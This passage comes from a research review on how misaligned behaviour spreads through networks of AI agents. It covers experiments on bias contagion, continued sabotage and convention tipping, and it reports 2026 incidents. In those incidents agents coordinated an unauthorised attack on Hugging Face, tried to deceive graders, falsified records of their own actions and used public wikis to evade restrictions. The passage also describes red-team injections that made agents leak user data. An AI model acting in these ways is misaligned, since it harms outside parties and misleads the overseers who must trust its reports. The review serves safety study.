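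In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation alone could have a similar effect. They used six agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and repeated the test on a small Llama model. For each of ten animals, they searched all three-digit numbers for those that most increased the model's preference for that animal. They told the first agent to favour one of these numbers and share its enthusiasm. Each agent wrote to the next, and the researchers then asked all six to name their favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

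Conversations about random numbers could also change the agents' answers, so they serve as the baseline. The table shows how often agents named the target animal after conversations about the selected numbers, divided by how often they named it after conversations about random numbers, averaged over ten numbers of each kind.

| Steps from the biased agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
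| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Median of the ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Five steps away, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. This bias weakens as it passes from agent to agent, whereas an idea that agents copy exactly can spread as easily at the tenth step as at the second. Longer paths between agents should therefore give more protection against the bias. Mixing models might also help, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model.

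Weckbecker and colleagues found no significant difference between a one-way chain and one in which replies travelled back to the start. The last agent receives its message by the same route in both, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of topology. The researchers expect star networks to be especially vulnerable because every agent is close to the hub, but they did not test one. They also describe earlier work inconsistently, stating in one place that dense graphs spread errors less and in another that sparse graphs do.

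The evidence that misalignment spreads this way is much weaker. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to raise the model's accuracy on 684 questions about common misconceptions with numbers chosen to lower it. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. These differences were statistically significant, but 0.4 points is only about three questions. Accuracy was 78.7% with a neutral prompt, and conversation about any of these numbers lowered it by several points. The original subtitle of *Thought Virus* referred to "viral misalignment", but the version listed by the ICML machine-learning conference refers to subliminal biases.

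### Hostility learned from other players

Agents can also become less cooperative without anyone trying to convert them. Chang and colleagues gave an agent with an ordinary prompt personality questionnaires before and after five rounds of a three-player game. In some games, both opponents also had the ordinary prompt. In others, one opponent had a benevolent prompt and the other had a malicious prompt that encouraged lying.

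The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in four antisocial traits, such as a belief that the ends justify the means. In the last two columns, the ordinary player also received reminders before every turn.

| Model | Ordinary opponents | Benevolent and malicious opponents | Same, with the prompt repeated | Same, with the prompt and its own values repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
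| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Two of the models became more antisocial even among ordinary players, so part of this drift comes from the game rather than from other agents' traits. The extra change with a malicious opponent is the better estimate of contagion, and it is large only for Llama and DeepSeek.

Repeating the agent's prompt often made matters worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to values that a model has but its prompt does not state, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the prompt began by calling the agent a competitive game player, so each repetition encouraged competition. Adding statements that reflected the model's own initial values worked better. But the researchers took those statements from the same collection as the questionnaires, so some of the improvement may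 come from the agent agreeing with sentences it had just read.

All the games used the same fully connected graph. The researchers also did not pair the changed agent with a new partner to test whether it would pass on the hostility, although Papadopoulos and colleagues ran that kind of test with ideas.

### Misbehaviour already under way

An agent that takes over a task may also continue the previous agent's misconduct. Long projects don't fit in a single context, so agents often resume work from another agent's history, summary or files. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Their employer, the UK's AI Security Institute, later placed models in the middle of work that already contained sabotage. It reported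 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

Tests only for sabotage that a model starts by itself would miss this tendency. The rates are uncertain, because the tests cover few kinds of misbehaviour and models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment can spread more easily during deployment than during training, through shared context and codebases. It describes this as the most plausible route to consistently hostile behaviour in current AI systems, though still quite unlikely.

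The tests covered only a single handover, so the effect of how agents are connected has to be calculated. If 7% of agents continue sabotage at each handover, and each decision is independent, the sabotage survives two handovers about 0.5% of the time. If 50 agents pick up the same contaminated project, an average of 3.5 continue the sabotage. A single codebase that many agents use could therefore be riskier than a long chain of handovers, provided that agents treat what they find in files the same way they treat a work history in their own context.

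## Large simulations of convention and conformity

Most experiments with live agents involve only a handful, because every decision requires a call to a language model. That is too few to compare networks with and without large hubs. For one simple game, researchers have avoided this limit by measuring how a model responds in every situation the game can produce, then using the resulting table of responses to simulate thousands of agents.

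### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a population with no leader settles on a shared convention. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

1. Draw two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Its prompt describes its last five interactions: the word it picked, the word its partner picked, and the points it won or lost.
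3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds the interaction to its memory and drops the oldest one.

Every group of 24 agents settled on a single word from a choice of ten, even though no word was worth more than another and the prompt did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. With three of the four models, this happened within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each.

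One convention was favoured to win even when single agents had no initial preference. On its first move, Llama 3.1 picked the letters Q and M about equally often. After two mismatches in which it had picked M and then Q, it picked M 85% of the time. When it had picked Q and then M, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries add up over many interactions and make M the strong word, which usually wins, and Q the weak one.

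Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it is to overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with one word and added committed agents, which always pick the other. The critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention, ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word was established. Strong words were harder to overturn than weak ones. Similar experiments with people found a critical mass of about 25%.

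### From one model to 100,000 agents

When agents choose between two words, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned each memory into a prompt, recorded the probabilities the model gave to the two words, and scaled them to add up to 1 in a lookup table. A simulated agent finds its current memory in the table and draws a word with those probabilities, so the simulation needs no further calls to the model.

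To check the method, the researchers compared the table for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to by chance. In three more comparisons, live groups settled on each word about as often as simulated ones. These groups were fully connected, but an agent's answer depends only on its memory, so the same table should work on any graph.

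The simulations also showed that luck matters less in large groups, as in the Moran process. Above a certain size, populations that reach consensus always choose the strong word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large Llama populations never reached consensus.

### How links affect the speed of agreement

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used these tables to compare graphs. They simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs, such as "she" and "he". Each interaction took place on a randomly drawn link of one of four graphs:

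- the complete graph
- an uneven network, in which agents have between 4 and 100 links and an average of 8.6
- a nearly even network, with a minimum of 4 links and an average of 4.8
- a random network in which every agent has exactly 4 links.

For every model except Llama, consensus was fastest on the complete graph and slowest on the four-link network. QwQ populations of 10,000 took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the four-link network as on the complete graph, depending on the word pair. With 16 links per agent, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost vanished. Llama showed no consistent order, and for three of its word pairs the sparse networks were faster.

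The graph seldom changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every graph. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, for example, "she" won every run on the complete graph and "he" won every run on the four-link network.

To find out why sparse networks are slow, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which they reshuffled all the links before every interaction. Each agent kept its number of links but no longer had lasting neighbours. If every agent has four links, reshuffling makes each interaction a meeting of two random agents, as on the complete graph. The slowdown on the four-link network must therefore come from meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, not from having few links. Neighbours can agree on a word that conflicts with the rest of the population and keep reinforcing it.

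Lasting neighbours can also make consensus possible. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus on the complete graph, but they did in every run on the four-link network, typically within 80 rounds. When the researchers reshuffled the links, the agents never reached consensus. With "more" and "less", the other pair that failed on the complete graph, agents reached consensus in only 10% of runs on the four-link network with 1,000 agents, and in none with 5,000 or more.

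### Where committed agents have most effect

Passaro and colleagues also measured the critical mass in populations of 10,000, placing the committed agents at the hubs, at random nodes or at the least-connected nodes. In every condition, hubs required the fewest committed agents, or tied for the fewest, and the least-connected nodes required the most. The table gives medians over all models and words. The conversation columns, calculated from the networks' degree distributions, show the committed agents' share of the population's conversations.

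| Position of committed agents | Uneven network: share of agents | Share of conversations | Nearly even network: share of agents | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random nodes | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the uneven network, an attacker needs about 260 agents if they are placed at the hubs, 1,600 if placed at random and 3,500 if placed at the edges. In all three cases, these agents fill about one in six places in conversations, because each conversation uses a random link and an agent with ten times as many links takes part in ten times as many conversations. Position seems to matter mainly because it determines how often an agent speaks. The medians pool results from very different models, so this pattern may not hold for each one. It would also change if agents had a fixed number of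 conversations regardless of their links, as with the sender budgets of Niu and colleagues.

In the ten-agent star, the orchestrator takes part in every conversation and the workers hear only from it, so a single committed orchestrator would be enough to change the group's convention. The centre of a star was the worst starting point for a new behaviour under Birth-death updating, where other agents could overwrite it, but they cannot overwrite a committed agent.

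Two of Llama's weak words collapsed without any committed agents, on nearly every graph and with every placement. In seven other conditions, all with the committed agents at low-degree nodes, the convention changed only when the whole population was committed.

### Slower to form but easier to overturn

Three of the four models reached consensus most slowly on the four-link network. For two of them, GPT-4o and Phi-4, an established convention was also easiest to overturn on that network. The table shows the median critical mass with committed agents at random nodes.

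| Model | Established word | Four-link network | Nearly even network | Uneven network | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
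| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, the critical mass rises steadily from the four-link network to the complete graph. The order is reversed for Llama's strong words. So few agents are needed to overturn Llama's weak words that the graph makes no significant difference. QwQ's strong words show no clear trend.

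Both effects probably arise because agents keep the same neighbours. The four-link network is equivalent to the complete graph once its links are reshuffled, so fixed neighbours must account for the difference between them. If 12.8% of agents are committed, the critical mass for Phi-4's strong words on the four-link network, every agent on the complete graph meets a committed partner 12.8% of the time. On the four-link network, about 8% of agents have at least two committed neighbours out of four, so they hear the new word in at least half their conversations. They can adopt it, reinforce one another and convert the agents around them. In a population with no convention yet, similar pockets form around both words and hold out against each other, which delays consensus. Passaro and colleagues did not track such pockets, and some models respond differently, as Llama did with its strong words.

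Whether removing links helps a developer depends on whether the agents already share a convention worth keeping. In a team of new agents, it may give people more time to intervene before the team settles on a bad convention. If the agents already share a good one, it may let a smaller group of persistent agents replace it. The isothermal theorem predicts no such drawback for regular graphs.

### Longer memories and more words

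The table method works only because the game is tiny. A memory of ten interactions would require 1.4 million entries, and ten words with a memory of five would require more than ten billion. The large simulations therefore leave out arguments, evidence and the results of work. Both words score equally well, so the measured critical masses apply to arbitrary conventions and not to behaviours that bring a reward, such as cheating on tests. The agents pick a word before giving reasons, and they meet anonymously, so they cannot recognise a partner that never switches words. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each population ran on only one of them.

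Changing only the length of agents' memory can reverse which networks settle faster. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game with 16 live agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which chose from ten words. They used eight networks in which every agent had three links. Four of the networks had short paths between all agents, and the other four had clusters or long paths. When agents remembered two interactions, the networks with short paths settled in 419 interactions and the others in 926. When agents remembered ten, the networks with short paths took 615 interactions and the others 190.

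The clustered networks settled quickly because different clusters fixed on different words rather than agreeing on one. On both kinds of network, more words survived when agents remembered more. Agents that connected separate parts of a network matched their partners less often because they heard conflicting words. A developer who checked only whether pairs of agents worked well together would miss this division, since 89% of late interactions still succeeded in the clustered networks with the longest memory.

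An attacker has more ways to overturn a convention when agents have more words to choose from. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used eight emotions as the words and calculated the critical mass for replacing each one with each of the others. The agents were fully connected, ran on four open models and remembered three interactions. The critical mass depended on both the established word and its replacement. In DeepSeek populations, 3% of agents could move the rest from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took 63%.

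An attacker can exploit this by promoting an intermediate word first. No number of committed agents could move a DeepSeek population directly from "anticipation" to "trust", but some two-stage routes succeeded. This result assumes that each abandoned word is no longer available. When the two words competed directly, a population that had settled on "trust" went back to "anticipation" without any committed agents, so the two-stage change might not last if the old word remained in use. Under 10% of routes through one intermediate word required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

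Timing can help an attacker too. In one case, a Qwen population had the words "sadness", "surprise" and "fear" available throughout, and moving it directly from "sadness" to "fear" took 17% of agents. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise" and then switching to "fear". The population stayed with "sadness" if the group switched too early and settled on "surprise" if it switched too late. Such a window for switching existed for fewer than one in five transitions. Flint and colleagues suggest that defenders could also use intermediate conventions to lead a population away from a bad one.

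### Conformity that outlasts its cause

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on topics from energy policy to cats and dogs, instead of letters or emotion words, which have no safety content. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. At each step, one of 50 agents saw a list of all the others' current opinions and stated which opinion it supported. It had no memory and did not see its own previous answer.

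Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A was close to

**½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]**

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference for A. If every agent follows this rule, the expected value of m after they all update is tanh(β(m + h)), so the population is in balance when m = tanh(β(m + h)).

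This equation can have more than one stable solution. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. Faced with an even split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, and a population that starts evenly divided moves to A. But if more than about 72% of agents start with B, the population moves towards B and stays there, with about 94% support. In general, a stable majority against the model's preference is possible if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

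√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. Stronger conformity lets a population hold out against a stronger preference.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for the GPT model. De Marzo and colleagues confirmed the prediction by starting populations with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. They also added 35 stubborn agents to a Gemma population of 50 and later removed them. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, the population kept the stubborn agents' opinion after their removal. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Removing the source of a misaligned behaviour may therefore not be enough to restore the usual behaviour.

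De Marzo and colleagues call these states misaligned because the agents hold an opinion they would have rejected as a group if they had started evenly divided. Misaligned in this sense does not imply harmful behaviour, and some of the opinion pairs are matters of taste. The prompt gave agents no information except other agents' opinions, which probably encouraged conformity. Every agent saw all the others' opinions, so the experiment did not test whether fewer links would prevent such states or help them persist.

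### Agreement without influence

A population can also agree without any influence between its members. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid, where each saw the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and chose its own. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral 7B, all small and open. De Nobili fitted the answers with one number for the model's own bias and another for the influence of each neighbour.

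In all three models, bias affected agents' answers more than their neighbours did. Neighbours had the most influence on Llama at the lowest sampling temperature, where its answers vary least. Even there, the fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still answers "yes" about 94% of the time. Mistral populations were almost unanimous at every temperature tested. Each agent would have given nearly the same answer alone, so an observer who saw only the final grid might wrongly conclude that an opinion had spread along the links.

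Cutting links would do little to stop agreement that comes from agents sharing the same model. A developer can check for this by changing only the neighbours' answers in an agent's prompt. If the agent's own answer rarely changes, the agreement comes from the shared model rather than the network.

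## Observations of agent systems in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which agents could influence which others. Agents in use sometimes communicate outside the links their developers provide. In several incidents in 2026, agents that developers had meant to work alone found ways to exchange messages, and plans and habits then spread among them.

### A message board in a package store

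On the evening of 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises. Each agent worked in its own closed environment and had no tool for contacting the others. But they all installed software through the same package store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. A day later, an agent that could not solve its exercise used the store to post a request for help. Others found the request and began posting their own messages.

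For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents in the attack had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were trying to learn how to deceive the program that would score them.

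Any agent that found the board could read everything on it. In the communication graph, the board was therefore a node linked to all its users, like the shared file in the ten-agent system. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Some agents in this open network soon became hubs for delegating work. An agent with a large budget took over the founder's notes and began to assign tasks. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% two days later, as other coordinators became more active.

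### How the attack spread

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The exercises had been impossible from the start, so their impossibility cannot explain why hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours of a single post.

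Most of the agents probably had a motive before the post gave them an opportunity. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

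A false belief also helped keep the attack going. Many agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises by cheating, but didn't submit them because they believed the scoring program would check how they had got the answers. Some agents had read about such a check in the paper that introduced ExploitGym and warned the others on the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

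In a few cases, the records show one agent changing another's decision. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Other agents agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, after "recruiters" on the board argued that the results would help hundreds of others. Training to cooperate with other agents might explain that choice, but a wish to pass their own exercises cannot.

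Agents also sometimes stopped one another. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another refused on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the plan. Some agents read the board and declined to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did.

### Copying and independent invention

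The transcripts of the agents' reasoning allow some habits to be traced from their first appearance. One was using a mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave messages for a particular agent.

1. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox and announced it. Nobody ever used it.
2. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble finding its messages on the crowded board and created a mailbox of its own. Its reasoning presents this as a new idea, and the investigators believe it did not know about the first one.
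3. About eight hours after that, another agent looked at a newly created mailbox, reasoned that it should use "this new convention", and made one for itself.

Only the third step is clearly copying, but a count of mailboxes would have treated all three agents alike. The second agent's mailbox was used, unlike the first, though no colleague left a message there for about five hours. By the end of 13 July, the board held more than 19,000 mailbox messages.

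The same thing happened with methods for falsifying the record of an agent's own actions. At least three agents seem to have found such methods independently, but few others adopted them. Then another agent published a version with ready-made code and instructions. By the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, and the total eventually reached at least 96, or about 7% of those studied. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods may have failed to spread because their inventors did not publish them in a usable form, but they warn that their reconstructed times could be wrong. If they are right, how often agents copy a behaviour depends partly on how well its inventor explains it, so a behaviour has no single value of r.

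### The board's return

The agents had used another board before the July one. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first note between agents to 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the package store fail. Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, but those in charge of the response did not yet understand how important the board was.

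Testing resumed on the evening of 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within 20 hours. Six hours later, another agent created the main board, unaware that agents had already set up a smaller one that day.

Training may explain the quick return. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The company thinks the habit grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to delegate work and talk through an official tool. The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned, so a new agent could rebuild the channel without having read the old board. A graph of messages between running agents does not show behaviour spreading through training in this way.

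Near the end of the period, at about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. By then or soon after, all eleven hubs, the agents they had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack, had stopped. Activity fell sharply. The loss of the hubs might explain the decline, but so might the loss of many ordinary agents at the same moment or the attack's failure to produce the information the agents wanted.

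The board could still influence agents that arrived after its early users had gone. On 13 July, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, to prevent others from impersonating them. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group discovered the board and copied the practice from the first group.

### Whether the agents were already inclined to cheat

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on it were not a random sample. They may have been easy to influence, because their peers' behaviour helped to justify what they were already doing.

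OpenAI's figures support this argument. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. About 95% of the participants ran on the same research model, so nearly all of them had the same training as well as being in the same situation.

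The share of agents that join an attack does not determine how much cutting links would reduce participation. Suppose that 90% of the agents on a board join an attack. If each would have joined anyway, removing the board changes nothing. But if only 20% would have joined alone, and each of the others joins with probability 0.875 after reading about the attack on the board, the total is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875, or 90%, and removing the board would reduce it to 20%.

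The timing of the July attack is closer to the second case, because most agents joined only after the method appeared. However, the timing cannot show how many would have attacked some other target if they had never found the board. Estimating that would require data on how agents with the same exercises behaved without the board. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed contain no such group, because nearly all of them came from a search for agents that had used the board.

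In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions of its commercial products could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test did not change which agents could reach each other, so it does not measure the board's contribution.

The investigators' methods add some uncertainty. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The same model powered about 5% of the participants in the incident.

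### A public wiki

Other OpenAI agents had already built a message board on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported on 4 September 2026 that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site. The agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the messages while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents.

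The tasks seem to have been ordinary web research. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) describes them as part of a research benchmark that gave agents supposedly controlled access to the web. This suggests that improvised channels also arise outside hacking tests, where agents are told to break into systems. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* dates the first successful edit to 24 May and large-scale coordination to 16 June, and reports that the researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or under evaluation.

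This channel also survived an attempt to remove it. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup pages. One message on 19 June warned that the deletions were in alphabetical order and named a page to try if the current one vanished. Agents on the wiki stayed in contact by telling one another where to go next, whereas new agents on the package store had to reinvent the board after it was erased.

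The researchers inferred OpenAI's involvement from several clues. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a connection with the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that it sometimes uses, and its employees later visited the site repeatedly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story appeared. Within days, journalists reported traces on at least ten other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher had set up in 2008.

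The evidence of spread is weaker here than for the July board. Outsiders could see what the agents wrote, but not what they had read or how they reasoned. The number of agents is also uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, or about five per name. On the July board, where investigators could match names to transcripts, the average was about 53 messages per agent, not counting files. The wiki's agents may have had less time, or some may have used several names, so a new name does not necessarily mean another agent had taken up the habit.

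### Contact between separate test runs

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson's summary, copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

An agent that uses another's account is clearly building on what the other did, whatever the two have in common. But the summary does not give the number of agents or messages, so readers cannot tell from it whether the practice grew from one run to the next. Anderson adds that these agents, too, may have found one another only because they were already misbehaving. The case does show that training methods other than OpenAI's also produce agents with this tendency.

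### Microsoft's network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had been active for weeks. They could post in a public forum, vote on posts, trade and send one another direct messages. The platform's directory let any agent look up any other, so the communication graph was close to complete, but the agents chose whom to contact. The researchers planted attacks and watched what the agents did, so the study is part experiment and part observation.

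In one attack, an agent received a message with instructions to hand over its user's private data and forward the message to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message returned to the first agent after six steps and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so the invasion factor could not exceed 1 even if every agent complied. One copy moved around the group, and a single refusal would have ended the chain. If the message had told each agent to forward it to two others, the number of copies could have doubled at each step. Six successes out of six are consistent with a true compliance rate as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. Microsoft's researchers present the attack as a case study and do not state how many similar attempts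 failed.

A second attack started a rumour. The attacker, whom the researchers call Alice, persuaded a well-regarded agent called Bob to post that a third agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. Bob wrote 108 of the comments and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each, so the rumour spread less widely than the total suggests. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

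Waiting for confirmation did not always protect agents. In a third attack, Alice controlled three accounts that contacted the same agent about an invented audit and named one another as colleagues who could confirm it. Many targets checked with the other accounts and then gave up private information, though a minority refused to treat the accounts' agreement as proof. When a behaviour spreads by complex contagion, so that agents need several confirmations before adopting it, an attacker can supply those confirmations with fake accounts.

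Caution spread through the network as well. A few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages without being told to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before, and newcomers adopted its norms before facing any attack.

The shared wording is good evidence that agents learned from the post, since agents that became cautious independently would probably have used different words. How much the post improved security is less clear, because the agents had also seen more attacks by then and Microsoft's researchers published no success rates from before and after. In the search for mind viruses on a copy of Moltbook, by contrast, no purely verbal idea spread from post to post. Advice that helps agents protect their users may spread through a forum more easily than an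 instruction to copy a message.

### What the records leave out

The table compares the four cases.

| System | Who made the links | What spread | Best evidence of influence between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board in OpenAI's package store | the agents | a plan of attack, a false belief, ways of organising messages | agents' reasoning before and after they read a post |
| DseWiki | the agents, on a public site | answers and advice on avoiding restrictions | messages that direct others to new pages |
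| Public code repositories | the agents | accounts and plans | use of accounts made in other test runs |
| Microsoft's platform | the company, with contacts chosen by agents | planted instructions, a rumour, cautious norms | forwarded instructions and repeated wording |

None of the four cases includes a comparison with a different network. OpenAI did not run the same agents and exercises on a star or a ring, and Microsoft's researchers did not repeat their attacks with fewer links, so the cases cannot show whether another arrangement would have slowed the spread. The hubs also differed from other agents in ways besides position. The main coordinator on the July board had a much larger budget than most agents, so it might have been influential anywhere in the network.

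Growth is also hard to interpret. The number of agents on the July board rose partly because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Estimating the invasion factor from that rise would count newcomers that found the board by themselves as if existing users had recruited them.

Message records usually show who wrote a message but not who read it. On a public network such as Moltbook, an observer can build a graph from replies and look for hubs, but the graph won't show when an agent adopts a habit from a post without replying to it. In the graph of public comments on the rumour, Bob would appear as the largest hub, and Alice, who started it, would not appear at all. Influence can also leave no trace in the wording of messages. In another of Microsoft's tests, an agent turned a short instruction from Alice into a friendly questionnaire before contacting its target, so a search for repeated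 text would have missed the connection.

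## Designing communication and delegation graphs

### How current products connect agents

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, an orchestrator gives tasks to subagents. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its final message to the orchestrator. OpenAI says this separation helps performance because logs and test output would otherwise bury useful information in the main conversation.

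Both companies also cap delegation. According to Anthropic, subagents in Claude Code can start their own subagents up to three layers below the main conversation, and by default 20 can run at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, listed defaults of one layer and six agents at once in June 2026. These caps limit cost more than how many agents a behaviour can reach, because Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a session. If every agent in a three-layer tree delegated to nine others, the project would involve 819 subagents, running 20 at a time.

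Agents increasingly choose the links themselves. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's ChatGPT can delegate without being asked. In Claude Code with teams switched on, a subagent becomes a teammate if the lead gives it a name. Anthropic notes that Claude may do this on its own, without the tool asking the user to confirm. A star-shaped communication graph can therefore become nearly complete mid-project.

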